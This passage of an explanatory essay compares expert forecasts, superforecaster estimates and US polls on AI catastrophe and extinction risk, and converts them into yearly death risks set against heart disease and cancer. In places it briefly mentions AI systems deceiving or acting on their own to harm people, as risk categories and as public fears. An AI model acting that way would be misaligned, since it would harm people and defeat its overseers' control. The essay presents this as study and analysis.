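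A follow-up study gives little reason to think a better format would have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical of the danger, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they largely understood one another's arguments by the end. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides still differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and that neither had moved substantially.

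Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events soon. That risk is higher for questions with early deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers and the two groups had done about equally well overall, though both had underestimated AI progress.

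### Slow and rapid progress

The tournament's participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, which is still collecting forecasts. It has 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, and the Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked again about the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

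This time the organisers asked for estimates under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts.

| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
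|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the risk is five times as high for 2050 and 2100 and more than twelve times as high for 2030, though the 2030 risk is very low to begin with.

The scenarios describe the world only up to 2030. A forecaster who assumes slow progress until then may still expect very powerful AI in the 2040s, and the 2% for 2100 includes any risk from that AI. The slow row is therefore not an estimate of the risk if AI never gets much better than a good assistant.

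Faster technology accounts for only part of the difference between the rows. Someone who imagines AI matching the best humans by 2030 may also imagine that companies are competing fiercely or that governments have failed to act. The Institute therefore says the scenarios only partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into adopting protective rules long before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

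The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives overall expert estimates from the same wave, which assume no particular speed of AI progress: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both are closer to the slow row than to the rapid one, perhaps partly because most experts did not seem to expect rapid progress in 2025. In an earlier LEAP question, reported in the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts' figure for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%, against 28% for slow progress. The Institute later corrected its description of these figures, which are not quite probabilities of the two scenarios because the question asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would judge the state of AI. The rapid row is more relevant to readers who now expect rapid progress.

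The way Amodei's estimate has been quoted shows why panels define the outcomes they forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* that he has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but the words Axios quoted from him were about things going badly and did not mention extinction. The gap between his 25% and the panel's 2% may largely reflect this broader description of the outcome rather than a twelvefold disagreement about mass death.

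The overall 2% for 2050 is lower than the 5% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, despite four years of fast progress. The two panels differ too much for the drop to show that experts have become less worried. The earlier figure came from about 30 people, and roughly two in five of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. LEAP's panel is much larger, and its organisers chose it differently. The estimates for 2030 are nearly the same in both studies, 0.35% and 0.3%, but the earlier one covered about eight years and the later one only four and a half, so the later panel considered the near-term risk per year higher.

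The Institute also asked superforecasters and the public this question, but its summary of the wave gives medians only for experts. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed since 2022.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two thirds. Assuming slow progress, it was about 30%. Some experts who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war in which AI gave commanders false information could count as an AI catastrophe, while other forecasters might attribute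 it to nuclear weapons.

### Smaller disasters

The probabilities are much higher when the threshold for deaths is lower. In the same wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median member of the public 35%.

On this question, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, so their low 2022 estimates for extinction can't be explained by a general belief that AI is harmless. Expecting AI to cause a deadly accident is consistent with thinking it very unlikely to kill a large part of humanity.

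Assuming such an accident happens by 2050, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that 50% by each group's median estimate of the chance of an accident by 2050 gives a rough overall chance by 2035 of 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

Forecasters most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon came lower on the list. Most of these could kill 50 people without coming close to a global catastrophe. A single crash of a large passenger aircraft caused by AI would be enough.

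An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths falls between these events and the death of a tenth of humanity in scale. Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause such an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

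The organisers then described 13 things AI might become able to do and asked how each would change the forecast. The median expert's figure rose to 1.5% for several of them, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. The two groups were much closer on this event, which was specific and only a few years away, than they had been on extinction by 2100.

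The 0.3% is the risk experts expected for 2028, allowing for some chance that AI would reach these abilities by then, so it is not the risk in a world without AI. Since AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, the 1.5% is the more relevant figure.

The experts predicted that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in a separate scenario where AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. The first is for AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The second is for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen both customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not with the 1.5% that comes directly before it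 in the abstract of Williams and colleagues.

If the risk stayed at 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic within ten years would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline rate. But the experts' forecasts covered only 2028, and defences and AI may change a great deal over a decade.

The threshold for these epidemics, 100,000 deaths, is about 8,000 times lower than a tenth of humanity. If the baseline of 0.3% held every year from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The two studies asked different people, but together they suggest that forecasters expect very few human-caused epidemics to become global catastrophes.

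### Catastrophes that may kill nobody

MIT's Delphi study produced some of the highest percentages of any panel, though its estimates cover only five years. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Between rounds, members saw how the others had answered and read their reasons without names attached.

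Members rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the panel's mean for each risk, while the tournament and LEAP report medians.

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 AI risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with "dangerous capabilities" such as deception or designing weapons. Cyberattacks and weapons were next at 21.0%, then the concentration of power at 18.0% and competition between AI developers or states at 16.6%. The estimate for false or misleading information was 12.8%.

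The 21.0% could include catastrophic harm in any of ten areas, among them physical harm, financial loss, and damage to the environment, privacy and democratic norms. It therefore shouldn't be read as a one-in-five chance that AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks will kill a million people by 2030.

Suppose two panel members each give weapons and cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One is thinking of a cyberattack that costs $200 billion and kills nobody, and the other of an engineered disease that kills 2 million people. Both answers count as 20% in the panel's average, so readers can't tell from the published percentage which kind of catastrophe the members had in mind.

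The financial threshold may also be much easier to reach than the one for deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. On that path, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be well over $100 billion. Not all of that crime involves AI, and a member of the Delphi panel might not have counted many small losses as one catastrophe. Still, no comparable trend leads to a million deaths.

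The panel also gave estimates for a world in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks. Five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. One member defended a high rating for environmental harm by pointing to the energy that large AI models use. Environmental damage and unemployment can shorten lives, but neither the risk categories nor this member's comment suggests a sudden event with a million victims.

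The average member's estimate of the chance of a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks is at most 21.0%, because deaths are only one way for an outcome to count as catastrophic. The study doesn't narrow it down further, so the estimate could be 15% or well below 1%.

The 24 risks are not independent, so combining their separate chances as if they were would overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could make several other risks worse at once. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

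They also acknowledge that their panel may lean towards worry because some members volunteered to join and everyone rated the risks closest to their own work. Members did not need a record of accurate forecasts. After three rounds of discussion, they still disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe.

The researchers checked their results against forecasting platforms and found them consistent to within a factor of ten. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so it too can resolve "yes" without any deaths. They found the 2022 tournament harder to compare. Its medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but that catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, regardless of financial damage.

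## What the public expects

Pollsters have questioned far more people about AI and human survival than any expert panel includes, but they rarely ask for a probability. Respondents pick from a few phrases, such as "very concerned" or "somewhat likely", and the pollster publishes the share who picked each one.

Most of this polling is American. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked US adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question since (YouGov, 2023). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the firm Public First for Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)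 covers another poll from the same month.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
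| Public First for Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

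In the Politico poll, another 22% saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

Landymore describes the 17% who answered "almost certain" as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which does not necessarily mean they expect it to.

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share of voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll eight months later. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less extreme than ending the species, so the CBS result doesn't show how many Americans expect extinction.

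The way a pollster finds respondents also matters, especially for extreme answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares only surveys that recruit people at random, and leaves out online panels that anyone can join. To show what can go wrong with such panels, it cites a poll on one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Quinnipiac meets Roser's standard because it dials random telephone numbers. If Public First used a panel that people sign up for, some of the 17% may be careless or insincere answers.

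### Shares of people and probabilities

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters considered extinction likely. This figure is neither the chance of extinction nor the voters' average estimate of that chance.

A pollster who asks whether extinction is likely could find that 27% of voters say yes in each of two towns, even if the towns' average estimates of the chance are very different. If each town has 100 voters, 27 in the first might put the chance at 60% and 73 at 1%, for an average of 17%. In the second, 27 might put it at 95% and 73 at 40%, for an average of 55%.

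People also use "likely" for a wide range of probabilities. YouGov once asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 70% called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God. Those shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of people must have given both answers. But humanity can be wiped out only once, so the two causes can't both have a better than even chance. Unless these people contradicted themselves, they used "somewhat likely" for something they thought probably wouldn't happen. A quarter of Americans called extinction by alien invasion at least somewhat likely, and 44% said the same of AI. There is no reason to think respondents used the phrase more strictly for AI than for the other causes.

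How concerned people say they are depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much they dwell on it, as well as on how probable they think it is. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire, and pay for insurance every year, while thinking that the house will almost certainly never burn down. In the survey on nine causes of extinction, the order of the threats changed when YouGov ranked them by likelihood rather than concern.

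The Quinnipiac question makes agreement easier still by asking, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully answer "very concerned". Roser restates the result as 73% of Americans who "believe there is a risk", but the share who believe this could be well above 73%, because many of the 14% who were "not so concerned" may also believe there is a small risk.

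Some pollsters add a condition to their questions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree and still feel quite safe. Significant harm may also fall far short of extinction.

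Averaging these polls would not give a meaningful figure, because they measure different things. In 2026, 27% of voters called extinction likely, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk, and 73% were concerned. The average, 54%, is not the share of people who hold any particular view. It also isn't comparable to the 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023, which is a probability rather than a share of people.

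The Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of the public, as well as experts, for probabilities. The public thought a deadly or very costly AI accident by 2050 was less likely than the experts did. So the public wouldn't necessarily give higher probabilities than experts, even if a large share of people are worried.

### Change since 2023

Repeated questions are the best evidence of change because the wording stays the same, even if it's unclear exactly what respondents mean by it. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults again that November and found 43%, a drop little larger than the sampling error. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 that used the same phrase. Worry about extinction seems to have fallen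 over those twenty months, while AI improved a great deal.

The Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked general unease about AI since 2021 by asking whether its growing use in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 52% by the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three rounds since then, most recently in June 2026.

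The national figures hide a new political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with answers from September 2026:

| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023. Since then, concern has risen by 19 percentage points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives.

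The divide seems to have opened before September 2026. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Demographic traits together explained only 8% of the differences between people. In a YouGov survey published by March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In Pew's June survey, as Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The surveys asked different questions, and party is not the same as ideology, but together the results suggest that the gap appeared in late 2025 or early 2026.

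Partisan loyalty is one plausible cause, since President Trump has played down fears about AI and opposed slowing its development. But concern among conservatives did not fall, as it should have if Republicans had simply followed the president. The figures would fit better with liberals moving away from a technology that he promotes. None of the polls tests this directly.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for the Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll taken a few days earlier, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally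 likely to choose "almost certain".

### The September 2026 news

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Within days, Dario Amodei called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call. Public First began its interviews for Politico soon afterwards, on 13 September, and CBS News and Quinnipiac published their polls later that month.

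The Argument's 27% in early June and the 37% who told Public First in September that the risk was significant or almost certain are not a reliable measure of the effect. The ten-point difference could come entirely from the questions and the people who answered them, because The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, while Public First asked all adults to grade a risk.

Quinnipiac's polls on a related subject are easier to compare. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In the September poll, the figures were 53% and 34%. The news evidently didn't make people more pessimistic about AI in daily life, but they may still have become more afraid of extinction, which the question doesn't cover.

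The headline of YouGov's Economist poll, by contrast, describes concerns as "rising quickly". There are signs of a similar rise in Britain. Two days after the resignation, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is a third kind of wording, and someone could answer "realistic" while thinking the prospect remote. YouGov then published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about the technology. Worry about AI in general probably rose in both countries that month.

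The evidence on extinction is more limited. YouGov compares liberals' and conservatives' answers from 2023 with those from September 2026, so any effect of the news is mixed with the effects of three years of other events. Pew's question would be a good test of general concern, but Pew last asked it in June, more than two months before the resignation.

About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and 26% thought such statements were marketing, according to The Express Tribune. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Many people seem to think the companies are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to handle it.

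### A grave risk and a low priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it among their top two issues.

If 27% of voters consider extinction likely and 25% do so without naming AI as a top issue, then about 2% consider it likely and also name AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of the voters who consider extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen (4 in 73) of all other voters. Rounding makes both ratios approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter called it a top issue.

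Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think this is because voters see alarming possibilities, but the danger stays theoretical until it affects their own lives. As evidence, they note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. They expect opinion to move fast once the harm is real, as it did after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls before that decision had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI an important issue for voters.

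Another possible explanation is that many people don't really hold the belief they report. When a pollster raises a subject they rarely think about, they choose an answer that sounds about right. The YouGov survey on nine causes of extinction gives this some support, because one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including alien invasion. If so, the low priority people give the risk is a better guide to what they think than the belief they report.

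But people who use AI or say they know it well are more worried than others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if worry came mostly from inattention. In the same survey, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the share was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, and 36% overall. People tend to overestimate their own knowledge, and users differ from non-users in other ways, such as age. Even so, shallow answers are unlikely to account for all of the stated concern.

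Voters could give both answers without being confused or insincere if they expect the disaster to be far off. As Jain reports it, the extinction question had no deadline. A voter who expects AI to destroy humanity in two hundred years can reasonably care more about this year's rent. To test this explanation, a pollster would need to ask the same people how soon they expect the disaster and check whether those who expect it sooner rank AI higher.

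The ranking question also has only two places to fill, so a voter who puts AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. And people may leave out an issue when they see nobody to vote for on it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

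People express strong views on AI policy when pollsters ask about it directly. In that October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The Politico poll offered a starker choice between pausing development and continuing it, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. But people can strongly support such measures without letting them decide their vote, and answering a poll doesn't require them to give anything up.

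Many people also worry first about nearer harms than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Even when Quinnipiac asked only about harm to humanity, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to cause it, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

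AI may have become more important to voters since The Argument's poll, which came three months before the September news. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that 74% of respondents to the institute's June survey already expected AI to become a more important political issue.

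## How the estimates compare with deaths from heart disease and cancer

A probability can be converted into a risk of death and compared with the figures for heart disease and cancer, provided that it has a clear event and a deadline. This isn't possible with a poll answer such as "very concerned".

### Deaths from the two diseases

The National Safety Council estimates that, at 2024 death rates, an American has a 1 in 6 chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 1 in 7 chance of dying of cancer. The chance is 1 in 26 for stroke and 1 in 101 for a motor-vehicle crash.

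The odds for heart disease and cancer are probably a little too low. The Council multiplies a yearly death rate by life expectancy, a method that would put the lifetime chance of dying of any cause at about 71% instead of 100%. This happens because the US population is younger than it would be if every generation were the same size, so a smaller share of people are at the ages when most deaths happen. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that heart disease accounted for 22.2% of deaths that year and cancer for 20.2%, which suggests a lifetime chance nearer 1 in 5 for each.

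*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional US death counts for 2025. The latest worldwide counts are in the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) and, for cancer, in *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause | US deaths, 2025 | Yearly chance, US | World deaths | Yearly chance, world |
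|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 694,708 | 0.20% (1 in 490) | 9.5 million (2023) | 0.12% |
| Cancer | 622,832 | 0.18% (1 in 550) | 9.8 million (2024) | 0.12% |
| All causes | 3,094,593 | 0.91% (1 in 110) | 61 million (2023) | 0.75% |

Each yearly chance is the number of deaths in a year divided by the population, which is about 342 million for the United States and a little over 8 billion for the world.

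The two heart disease counts use different definitions. WHO's 9.5 million deaths are from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, while the US count also includes other heart conditions. The American Heart Association's *2026 Heart Disease & Stroke Statistics Update Fact Sheet* (2026) uses a still wider definition, attributing 19.41 million deaths in 2021 to cardiovascular disease of all kinds, including stroke. The choice of definition can therefore change the multiple in a claim such as "AI is five times as deadly as heart disease" by a factor of about two.

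### From an event to a personal risk

A forecast about the world becomes a risk for one person in a single step:

personal risk = probability of the event × share of people it kills.

The average person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is the chance that it happens multiplied by the share of people it would kill. For extinction, that risk equals the chance of the event, but for smaller catastrophes it can be much lower. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. This implies an average risk between about 1% (10% × 10%), if the event killed just over a tenth of people, and 10%, if it killed everyone. The range applies only to people who would otherwise still be alive when the event happens.

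The same people also forecast the chance of extinction, which narrows the range. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 were 12% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction. That implies a 9% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. A person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is then at least 3% + 9% × 10% = 3.9%, if such an event kills only a tenth, and at most 12%, if it kills nearly everyone. The same steps give 0.6% to 2.1% for the superforecasters. These ranges are approximate because each combines medians from two separate questions. Both are below the lifetime risk of dying from heart disease. The experts' range is well above the 1% lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, and the superforecasters' range includes it.

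The formula also assigns everyone the average risk. Extinction would kill everyone, but an event that killed a tenth of humanity might be an epidemic that spared some countries or a war that killed nearly everyone in a few. An American, a Nigerian and a New Zealander could then face quite different risks.

### Yearly rates

Estimates with different deadlines need a common period. If a risk stays constant at a rate *r* per year, the chance of escaping it for *T* years is e^(−rT). Setting that equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability over the whole period, and solving for the rate gives

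r = −ln(1 − p) / T.

Fortune (2026) also reports Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. With *p* = 10% and *T* = 10, the rate is 0.105 / 10, or 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, and the formula matters only for larger probabilities.

A risk of 1.05% a year is about five times the US death rate from heart disease and slightly more than the US death rate from all causes. If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI is at least as likely to kill the average American in a given year as everything else combined.

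Most of the other estimates come out much lower.

| Who | Estimate | Yearly risk for an average person | Compared with US heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% for extinction within ten years | Above 1.05% | More than 5 times |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | At most 0.39% | At most twice |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | At most 0.05% | At most a quarter |
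| Expert panel, 2026 | 2% for AI killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 0.008% to 0.08% | Between 1/25 and 2/5 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% for extinction by 2100 | 0.04% | A fifth |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | 0.005% | A fortieth |

Only Hubinger's figure clearly exceeds the figure for heart disease. The safety leaders' figure might exceed it too, but only if most of their 25% stands for deaths from AI, which their survey didn't establish. The rows for the 2022 tournament leave out catastrophes short of extinction, so they understate the total risk those groups see from AI.

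### When expected deaths match cancer's

Another way to compare is to ask how likely extinction would have to be for its expected deaths to equal cancer's. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year out of about 8.2 billion, so the break-even probability is

10 million / 8.2 billion = 0.12% a year.

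A yearly probability of 0.12% adds up to about 1.2% in a decade, 3% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. An event that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would need a yearly probability ten times as high, 1.2%, to match cancer. Sung and colleagues expect new cancer cases to rise by 67% between 2024 and 2050 as the population grows and ages. If deaths rise too, AI would need a higher probability of causing mass death to match them.

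A 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2050 is above the break-even point, so it implies more expected deaths than cancer would cause by then at today's rate. But cancer will almost certainly kill about 100 million people in the next ten years, while at the break-even rate there is a 98.8% chance that AI does not cause extinction in that time. At that rate, someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one risk to the other. A government might, because families and communities survive cancer deaths, while nobody would survive extinction.

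Economists use the same kind of conversion to judge how much to spend on prevention. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19 instead of a chronic disease. He estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its economic output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. The 2026 panel's 2% by 2050, spread evenly, gives the average person a risk of between 0.08% and 0.8% per decade. Covid's 0.3% lies inside that range, so even in forecasts where the risk from AI is well below that from heart disease, it can be similar to the risk from Covid.

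### Why constant rates mislead

All these yearly rates are accurate only if the danger is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes. If a 10% risk per decade continued until 2100, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. But Hubinger gave a figure for one decade and did not suggest that later decades would be as dangerous. If humanity got through the arrival of superintelligence safely, the risk might fall close to zero, and the total by 2100 would stay near 10%.

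The same mistake can also make a forecaster's yearly risk look too low. At a constant rate, a 10% chance by 2100 is 0.14% a year, below the US death rate from heart disease. But a forecaster who expects very capable AI in the early 2030s might put the whole 10% on the five years around its arrival. Their yearly risk would then be 2.1% during those years, ten times the heart disease rate, and zero before and after.

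The 2026 panel's medians suggest that experts expect the risk to be concentrated in certain periods, though less sharply. Assuming rapid AI progress, the medians imply that the yearly chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity is about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards. Assuming slow progress, it is about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% from 2050 to 2100.

Some people already plan around a short period of danger. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* is by a couple who had been giving half since 2014, then drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025 because they think this is "a critical window" for preventing a disaster. They would have much less reason to hurry if the risk were the same every year.

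The risk of death from heart disease and cancer is spread fairly evenly across years. US deaths from heart disease changed by less than 2% a year between 2023 and 2025, so last year's rate is a good guide to next year's. A yearly rate for AI, by contrast, is an average over a period that may contain a few very dangerous years and many safe ones.

### How age reverses the ranking

A person can die only once. Someone who dies of a stroke in 2031 can't die in an AI catastrophe in 2035, so the lifetime risk from AI has to allow for all the other ways of dying first. For each year, multiply the chance of still being alive at the start of it by the chance that AI kills the person during it, then add up the years:

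risk of dying from AI = S₁h₁ + S₂h₂ + S₃h₃ + …

Here *S* is the chance of being alive at the start of a year and *h* is the risk from AI in that year. Suppose a very old woman has a 12% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes and a 1% chance of dying from AI. Her risk from AI in the first year is 1%. She has an 87% chance of reaching the second year, which adds 0.87 percentage points, and about a 76% chance of reaching the third, which adds 0.76. Over ten years the total is 5.8%, compared with 9.6% for someone with no other risks.

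Statisticians sometimes deliberately ignore the chance of dying of something else first. Sung and colleagues put the worldwide risk of dying from cancer before the age of 75 at 11.0% for men and 7.6% for women, assuming "the absence of competing causes of death". That assumption makes countries easier to compare, because a high death rate from malaria doesn't make cancer look rarer. But it also means these figures aren't comparable with a personal risk from AI that allows for other causes of death.

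The next table applies the method to Americans of four ages over ten years, using the 2025 death rates that Ahmad and colleagues report for each age group. One column uses a 10% chance of extinction within the decade. Another spreads the expert panel's 2% chance evenly over the years to 2050.

| Age now | AI, if extinction has a 10% chance | AI, at the expert panel's rate | Any other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
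| 25 | 9.9% | 0.08% to 0.8% | 1% |
| 45 | 9.8% | 0.08% to 0.8% | 4% |
| 65 | 9.2% | 0.08% to 0.8% | 15% |
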